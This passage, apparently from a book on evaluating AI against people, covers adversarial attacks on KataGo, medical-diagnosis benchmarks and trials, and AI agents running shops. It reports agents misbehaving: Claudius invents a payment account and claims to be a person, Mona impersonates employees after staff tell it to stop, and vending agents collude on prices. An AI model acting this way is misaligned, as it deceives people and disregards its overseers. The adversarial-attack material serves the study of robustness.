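People can also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo without help from a computer. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo with no connection to the team. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

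The adversary also won 5 of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against that program. ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record gives a confidence interval of 83% to 100% for its win rate. That record may well be an accurate guide to how the program would do against similar professionals, but nothing in it suggested that a novice-level player could win.

### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding positions from the attack to the program's training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the attack.

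*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's method, after another year of training. The second alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the retrained KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points on the board, and Wu had suggested that this might lead it to judge small groups correctly but fail on large rings.

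New adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, KataGo of December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, KataGo of May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
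| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. The other attacks still targeted rings, with different shapes and surroundings. A person who understands the trick can handle all of them about equally easily, but the programs had to learn each variation nearly from scratch.

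The defences gave some protection. The separately trained adversary that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Protecting against any one known attack also took few resources. But gaining this protection made the nine-round version weaker in ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of their games. The transformer's result is weaker evidence than the others, because its adversary had more than four times as much training as the program it attacked.

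Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents of its own strength may never build or attack a large ring, so it may never learn what happens to one. They suggest training against a much wider variety of attacks, or with methods that maintain a population of different players. Methods that find weaknesses with less compute would also help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which searches directly for situations that a policy handles badly, without training an adversary.

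### Opponents who are not trying to break the system

Defenders of a contest result can reply that ordinary opponents do not play like this, which was true of KataGo's opponents for years. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

A system's average strength is what matters when nobody gains by defeating it and the people who use it resemble those in the test. A student who reviews Go games with KataGo, for example, has no reason to build traps for it. Nor are the parcels that a sorting robot handles chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

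A win rate against ordinary opponents is a poor guide when someone profits from the system's mistakes, as an enemy pilot or a fraudster would. Suppose a system wins 99% of ordinary games but only 3% of those in which the opponent uses a known attack. It still wins 98% overall if one opponent in a hundred uses the attack, but only 51% if half of them do. A contest held before anyone has found the attack measures the system at its best. The share of attackers is likely to rise once the method spreads. The ring attack took thousands of days of processor time to discover, but Pelrine learned it from game records, and online players then found further variations.

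Some people fall between these cases because they do not want the system to fail but will take advantage of it. Few drivers would try to make a self-driving car crash, but many might cut in front of one if they learned that it always gives way.

An attacker also needs access to the system it wants to beat. Wang and colleagues' adversary trained by playing a vast number of games against an unchanging copy of KataGo, but an enemy air force could not normally do this with another country's software. Developers can make such training harder by keeping a policy secret, limiting how often outsiders can query it, or changing it regularly. Secrecy offers less protection when the system resembles a public one, since the ring attack also worked against programs it had not been trained on.

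Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for worst-case performance that does not depend on the opponents. An observer who knows how the game will go picks a moment for a person of ordinary skill to take over. If that person would reliably do much better, without being told what is coming, the system is not "human-robust". KataGo does not meet this standard, although it plays at a superhuman level on average. The standard is useful to anyone planning to replace people with a system because it identifies mistakes that those people would not have made.

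### What makes a comparison fair

A match in July 2026 shows how much the conditions can affect a contest between a person and a program. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

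Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose these terms to give both sides roughly equal chances. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline. The article also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap at least three years earlier.

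Shin's result was still impressive. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly on the same two-stone terms, and that most experts expected Shin to lose. But two wins in three games give an interval of 9% to 99% for his win rate. The match was also designed to be close, which is different from being a fair comparison. The result helps to show how large a head start the best human needs against KataGo, but not how KataGo compares with people at any job.

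To support a claim that a system could do a job better than the people who do it now, evaluators should compare it with a sample of ordinary staff working as they normally do. A single champion is the right opponent for a claim about the best human. Each person's results should be published, because the number of people tested limits what evaluators can conclude more than the number of rounds does.

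Those people also need time to practise. An agent may have had the equivalent of years of training in the contest's simulator, while its human opponent is using the simulator for the first time. Swift's opponents had a week on the track, which is better than no practice, but some people need longer than others. A better rule is to let people practise until their scores stop improving, and to publish their practice scores.

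Unfamiliar equipment can lower a person's score even after practice. A pilot in a virtual-reality headset cannot feel the aircraft accelerate, and the simulator's control stick may respond differently from a real one. Evaluators can estimate this effect by having the same people perform a similar task on their own equipment. If they do much worse in the simulator, part of the AI's lead comes from the equipment.

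Human opponents should have the tools, colleagues and time they would have on the job. In some medical comparisons, physicians had to work without reference materials, which few would do when treating a difficult case. Where workers already use AI, the system should be compared with a person using AI, because a system that beats an unaided person may add nothing to what that pair already achieves.

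Stakes are harder to reproduce. A simulated crash doesn't hurt anyone, so people may take risks that would be foolish in a real aircraft, or make less effort. Money can restore some of the motivation. Shin, for example, played for 250 million won and a car. But a prize for winning doesn't discourage recklessness unless the contest also penalises crashes. A fair contest penalises both sides for errors roughly in proportion to the harm those errors would do in deployment, and its organisers should acknowledge that such penalties can't reproduce the fear of death.

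Human opponents need a chance to study the AI. 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost heavily to KataGo in the first game after unexpected early moves. For the second, Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. If the match had been only one game, the only result would have been Shin's defeat.

For a system that will face the same opponents repeatedly, evaluators should report two scores. The first should come from opponents' first games against the system, and the second from games played after they have had weeks to study a frozen copy and its game records, with a prize for beating it. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so those games could supply only the first score. The second test should include opponents trained as Wang and colleagues trained theirs, because that training exposed weaknesses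 that experts had missed in years of play. If the developer plans to update the system after deployment, the test can allow updates too, but no faster than they would arrive in the field.

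## Simulated patients and real ones

Microsoft has twice compared the same AI system with physicians at medical diagnosis. In 2025 it barred the physicians from looking anything up. In 2026 it made the comparison fairer by letting them use references, and the AI's lead shrank but remained large. In both comparisons a language model played the patient. Studies with real people suggest that simulating the patient can affect the result even more than barring physicians from using references.

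### How a published case becomes a game

The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes difficult cases as teaching exercises. Each article gives a patient's history, examination and test results, and ends with the diagnosis. A reader who receives all of this at once never has to decide what to find out next, which is a large part of a physician's work. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) restored those decisions in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by turning 304 of the cases into a game called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench.

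The player, a person or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The player can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order a test, or name a diagnosis, which ends the game.

A language model called the gatekeeper answers the questions. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, but is instructed to reveal a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. A player who orders "blood work" is refused and has to name the blood test. The gatekeeper also declines to interpret results or give hints.

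A published case covers only the questions and tests that its doctors thought of. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to anything else, so players could tell that their request did not lead toward the diagnosis. Microsoft's researchers therefore had it invent a plausible finding that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

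That review shows that the gatekeeper rarely leaked the answer, but not that the invented findings match what the tests would have found. Real tests produce false alarms and harmless abnormalities unrelated to the patient's illness. If the invented findings include fewer of these, an unnecessary test is less likely to mislead a player than a doctor in a hospital.

The game also keeps a running total of costs. Each round of questions counts as a visit and costs $300, and tests cost what a large US health system charged for them in 2023. These costs discourage players from ordering every available test, but they leave out pain, risk and delay. A biopsy result arrives as quickly as a temperature reading, and the patient never gets worse while waiting.

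A second language model, OpenAI's o3, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and gives it a mark from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient would receive largely the same treatment. Microsoft's best system also ran on o3, so the same model produced and marked its answers. To check for bias, physicians at Microsoft marked 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 by human players. They disagreed with o3 on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought its mark was too low. Marking errors therefore explain little of the difference between the AI and the physicians.

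### The 2025 comparison

Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the same case and another panel chooses among their answers.

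| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average bill per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, o3, which scored nearly 79% without the panel. The panel mainly reduced the cost of diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right answer for $795.

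The AI's scores cover all 304 cases, while the physicians attempted only the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so this difference did not inflate the AI's lead. The researchers also hid these cases from the system's developers until the design was final. The journal published most of them after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

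The physicians' score is harder to interpret. The 21 participants practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, so all would normally refer many such patients to specialists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Microsoft had a good reason to ban these, since a search could have turned up the published case with its answer.

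The physicians may also have scored lower because they worked quickly. They had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each, and most doctors would take longer to diagnose a case this hard.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians could not use references and included no specialists, and they ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. Microsoft's public announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), was less careful. It began with the claim that MAI-DxO's success rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians.

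### What references changed

Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* tested the effect of the ban. On the journal's cases, MAI-DxO scored 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. The 22% is close to the 2025 result, which suggests that the physicians had similar ability and that the references account for most of the rise to 36%.

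Allowing physicians to use references therefore cut the AI's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. The AI's success rate was 3.8 times the physicians' without references and 2.3 times with them. The ban on references had exaggerated the lead, but most of it remained in the fairer comparison.

The new study also included more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. MAI-DxO's score was about the same as on the journal's cases, while the physicians' score was considerably higher than before. Part of the AI's advantage in the original contest thus seems to come from the rarity of the diseases, since a language model's training text covers far more rare diseases than any one doctor has seen.

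A different test of emergency cases produced an even smaller lead. An OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The two studies used different models, cases and marking, so their scores are only loosely comparable. The OpenAI model also worked from text alone, whereas a doctor has to take in images, sounds and the patient's manner, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told the station that the AI was possibly ready for use, but that nobody yet knew how to introduce it in ways that improve care.

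In Microsoft's 2026 contest, the physicians still worked alone. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that they were not specialists working together, as might happen on a difficult case. The patients were still simulated, so the study could not show whether anyone would have recovered sooner.

The journal's cases also include no healthy people or people with harmless complaints, so a contest based on them cannot measure false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people who see a doctor about tiredness have a serious disease. A system that finds 8 of the 10 but wrongly suspects one in 10% of the other 990 would raise 107 alarms, 99 of them false. It could still score 80% on the journal's cases, even though its usefulness in a clinic would depend mostly on its 10% false alarm rate.

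Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. EconoTimes reports no start date. The patients would replace the gatekeeper, which answers every precise question accurately and in clinical language. The gatekeeper gives the player nearly perfect information about the patient, much as the AlphaDogfight simulator did about the opposing aircraft. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out symptoms they do not think matter.

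### When people describe the symptoms

A randomised study led from the University of Oxford measured what happens when ordinary people supply the information. The study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), recruited 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read a scenario and imagined having its symptoms at home. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the medical conditions behind their choice.

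Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, supplied the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

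When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. Their choice of action was not significantly different from the control group's. Using the models seems to have made people worse at naming relevant conditions, since the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

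The transcripts show where the accuracy went.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases, average of the three models |
|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 95% |
| Conversation between the model and a participant | 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 35% |

About 26 points of the drop came from conversations in which the right suggestion never appeared. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. Only seven of those participants supplied it later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

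At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. A contest between a model and a doctor would not measure this loss, because the model's answer goes straight to the judge.

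The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results either way. A person with a real headache can describe it in more detail than a script provides and has a stronger reason to take care over the answer, but may be frightened or confused. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk, and recommend more realistic tests once systems succeed with simulated patients.

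### Simulated users

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to simulate the patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether this would have revealed the problem. They gave a model the participants' scenarios and instructions and had it consult the same three chatbots in 300 conversations.

The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, versus under 35% for people, and chose the best action in 57.3%, versus about 43% for people. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the best action or none did.

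A simulation that overstated everyone's success by the same amount could still show developers which scenarios cause trouble, just as Hickok's robot simulator ranked its policies correctly. The researchers tested for this by fitting a line to the human and simulated scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. A slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes for the three chatbots were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the choice of action, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions.

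These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot. The margin of error on the last one is 0.51, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But the results rule out a close match for all three chatbots, and developers who relied on the simulated users would have expected far better results than real people achieved.

Exam scores were no better at predicting how people would do with the models' help. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several scenarios, people using a model scored below 20% even though the model had scored above 80% on the corresponding exam questions.

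### Newer models

Data collection for the Oxford study ended in October 2024. Today's models are far more capable than the three it tested, so Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance. But more medical knowledge alone could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already did this 95% of the time when given the full scenario. Improvement would have to come from better conversation, such as asking about symptoms the person has not mentioned and making one clear recommendation. Newer models may well be better at this, but a higher exam score would not show it.

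There was more room for improvement in choosing the right course of action, and at least one newer product still often got this wrong. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and care that was more urgent than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. The study used written cases, so these errors occurred even without a confused or forgetful user.

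### AMIE: from actors to patients

Google has moved its medical chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), from simulated patients to real ones in stages. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) tested it in the format of a practical exam for medical students, in which actors play patients. The actors played 149 scenarios from clinicians in Canada, Britain and India. Each actor consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', and specialists who reviewed the conversations rated it higher on most measures.

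An actor is a more realistic patient than the gatekeeper because a person has to understand the question and put the answer into words. But the actor has studied the case and, unlike a real patient, knows which details belong to it. Text chat also favoured AMIE. The researchers call this an important limitation because the physicians were not used to consulting that way and could not see or examine the patient.

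Google then tested AMIE with patients who had urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. AMIE took their histories and suggested possible diagnoses while a physician watched each conversation, ready to step in. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons and that patients and clinicians responded well.

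The study included 98 patients at one hospital, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). None of the 98 conversations was stopped, which is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3.7%, or about one patient in 27, by the exact method used above for contest scores. Physicians also corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, so the lack of stops does not mean that AMIE made no mistakes.

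The clinic study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE still outperformed physicians when the patients were real, or whether patients were better off for having used it. Its purpose was to find out whether a larger trial would be safe and practical, and the results support running one.

### AI alongside clinicians

In many real uses, the AI assists a clinician rather than replacing one, and the question is whether the two together do better than the clinician did before. A high score for the AI alone does not answer that question. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, although the AI alone did better than both.

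Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, spent years developing decision support for its clinicians. It first built decision trees into its electronic records, but these covered only some common conditions. An early assistant based on a language model helped somewhat. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda also learned from that trial that the tool had to step in at the important decisions without tiring clinicians with alerts. The next version, AI Consult, checks a clinician's entries during the visit and flags possible errors.

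OpenAI and Penda compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study involved real patients and working clinicians, so its results don't have to be extrapolated from a simulation. But the reviewers judged the visits from written records, and a tool that improves a clinician's notes can make the care look better than it was. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in patient outcomes.

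The strongest field evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer from the image and sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also advised the radiologists as they read.

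The researchers first checked that this was safe. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that after 80,033 women had taken part, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women had been detected in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. In the full trial of about 106,000 women, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% fewer readings to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

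Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, in results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Many of these are cancers that the screening missed. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, combines the two counts:

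sensitivity = detected at screening / (detected at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply about 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.78 without. If AI had not reduced interval cancers, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer appearing afterwards.

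Screening in the AI group detected roughly six extra cancers for each interval cancer avoided. Some of the others would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

| Study | Who used the AI | What it measured | Comparison |
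|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, 2026 | Nobody, since the patients were simulated | Accuracy of the AI's diagnosis | Physicians with and without references |
| Bean and colleagues | People with written scenarios | Accuracy of people's answers | People using their usual sources |
| AMIE, 2026 | Patients at a clinic | Safety stops and acceptance | None |
| Penda Health | Clinicians treating patients | Clinicians' errors | Clinicians without the tool |
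| Swedish mammography trial | Radiologists | Detected and interval cancers | Two radiologists per scan |

Interval cancers are closer to what patients care about than a diagnostic score, but they are rare, so even this trial could not measure the effect precisely. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates above correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 94 without. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13, so the reduction of 12 was not statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence that halving the readings for most scans did not lead to many more missed cancers. Deaths from breast cancer are even rarer and can come many years after screening, so a trial that measured them would need more women and much more time.

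## Software agents: simulated shops, hacking contests and live systems

The Swedish radiologists could overrule the software on any scan. A software agent usually works with less supervision. It is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as sending an email or running a command, receives the result and chooses again, often thousands of times. Developers have tested agents in simulated shops and computer networks, and have also used them in real ones. The real shops have mostly done worse than the simulations suggested. The evidence on hacking is mixed, and some tests have understated what agents can do.

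### A simulated vending machine

The company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether a language model can run a simple business for months. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and pays a $2 daily fee. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The agent can search the web, send emails, keep notes and check its stock and bank balance. A second AI agent stands in for a human helper who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. To buy stock, the agent addresses its emails to real wholesalers, but GPT-4o, a language model, writes the replies using information about each company. The goods arrive a few days later.

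A program calculates how much the simulated customers buy, and the customers never speak. For each product, GPT-4o sets a usual price, a typical number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink usually costs $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, charging $2.50, or 25% more, reduces sales by 1.5 × 25%, or 37.5%. The program then adjusts sales for the weather, the day of the week, the month and the variety of products on offer, and adds random noise.

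The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold stock at the price the agent paid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and on average finished well ahead of the one person who tried the task.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five runs | Person, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Average final net worth | $2,218 | $844 |
| Lowest final net worth | $476 | $844 |
| Average units sold | 1,560 | 344 |
| Simulated days | About 124 on average | 67 |

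The person had never seen the task before and played for five hours. The simulated business ran for 67 days in that time, about half as long as Claude's average run, so Claude had more time to make money. Claude still made more per day, about $14 compared with the person's $5. But one run by a beginner is weak evidence of how well people can do.

Claude was also less reliable than its average suggests. In its worst run it sold nothing. Only one of its five runs ended with more cash than the $500 it started with, and that was not the run with the highest net worth. In the highest-scoring run, Claude kept ordering new products instead of refilling the machine from its storage. The scoring counted this growing stock at full value, though a real owner would have had to sell it to get the money.

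Most failures began when the agent misunderstood a delivery date. The supplier's email gave an expected date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, though they might come later in the day. In Claude's shortest run, it concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the $2 fee kept coming, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude kept selling for an average of 51 days after its working memory filled up, so lack of memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. A human helper in a real shop might have told the agent to wait until the afternoon, so in this respect the simulation may have been harder than running a real shop.

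### Project Vend

Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic then gave an agent a real shop. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, who could message Claudius on the office chat system.

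Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it offered a staff discount even though almost all its customers were staff. It quoted prices without checking its costs, so it sold tungsten cubes, which were popular in the office, for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it once claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

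Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", though it expected better tools and better models to fix most of the problems.

Vending-Bench could not have revealed the discount problem because its simulated customers respond to a high price by buying less, while a real customer may ask for a lower price and keep asking. Like the simulated patients who described their symptoms too clearly, these customers lacked the human behaviour that caused the trouble.

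Claudius's customers were not typical either. Many of them worked on AI and enjoyed testing what they could get away with, so the shop may have lost more than it would have in a train station. However, the machines Andon Labs ran elsewhere had similar trouble. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of its real agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One sold credits at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from customers on very poor terms.

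A second post titled *Project Vend* (December 2025) described a much better period. Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and had given Claudius records of its customers, a stock system that showed what each item had cost, and a web browser. Claudius now had to follow a checklist, looking up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second agent acted as chief executive and set targets. The business opened branches in New York and London and became profitable.

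Anthropic considered the checklists one of the most effective changes, but it had replaced the model, tools and procedures within a few months, so the profits can't show how much each contributed. The Decoder notes that the agent was still open to manipulation and prone to legal errors. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that American law bans trading in onion futures. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, talked it into giving away its entire stock. They were trying to break it, so their result measures its worst-case performance, while Anthropic's profits are closer to an average.

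### The shops of 2026

Andon Labs next gave agents whole businesses to run. In San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop, Andon Market, with $100,000 to spend. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna chose the design, stock and human staff, though people helped with the lease and permits.

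The shop sold books, games and many candles. By late April it had lost $13,000, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). By September Luna had $60,000 left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

An agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April. *The barista is human* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in sales within its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, much of the money having gone on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the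 model cost at least as much as the café took in.

Some of Mona's mistakes came from not knowing the cafe it was running. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for sandwiches. In Vending-Bench, the eggs and tinned tomatoes would only have been products that sold well or badly.

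Other mistakes affected people outside the business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name because it expected a person to get a faster answer. Staff told it to stop, but it did it again under another employee's name. Willison objected to experiments that impose on outsiders in this way. A simulated shop's score would not have measured the burden on them.

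Vending-Bench had correctly pointed to one weakness, losing track of things over a long period. In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance rules it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

These accounts don't show that a person would have done better. New shops often lose money in their first months, whoever runs them, and the falling balances include one-off costs. Andon Labs also told PYMNTS that the café was not a commercial venture. A fair test would need a human manager running a similar shop on a similar street with the same budget, and Andon Labs has not reported such a test.

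The accounts may also make the agents look more capable than they are, since people do all the physical work, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. The workers also correct or ignore bad instructions. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," but also called Luna a decent manager who was flexible about time off.

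### Higher scores, different tests

Simulated scores have meanwhile risen a lot. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance, so unsold stock no longer helps. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, but it calculated this from an assumed profit of about $206 a day, and no person has achieved it.

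In a competitive version, several agents run vending machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 came first in August 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The agents could email each other and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The score is based only on money, although real shopkeepers who agree on a minimum price usually break competition law.

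A more honest or cautious model may therefore score lower. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) found Opus 4.8 "much worse" at the simulation than Opus 4.7, but better aligned than other recent Claude models. According to a post collected by Backlist, Opus 4.8 also scored low because it coped badly with agents that tried to take advantage of it. That weakness would matter in a real shop too, and a single balance can't show whether a low score comes from it or from good behaviour.

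| Business | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $500 grew to $2,218 on average, including stock |
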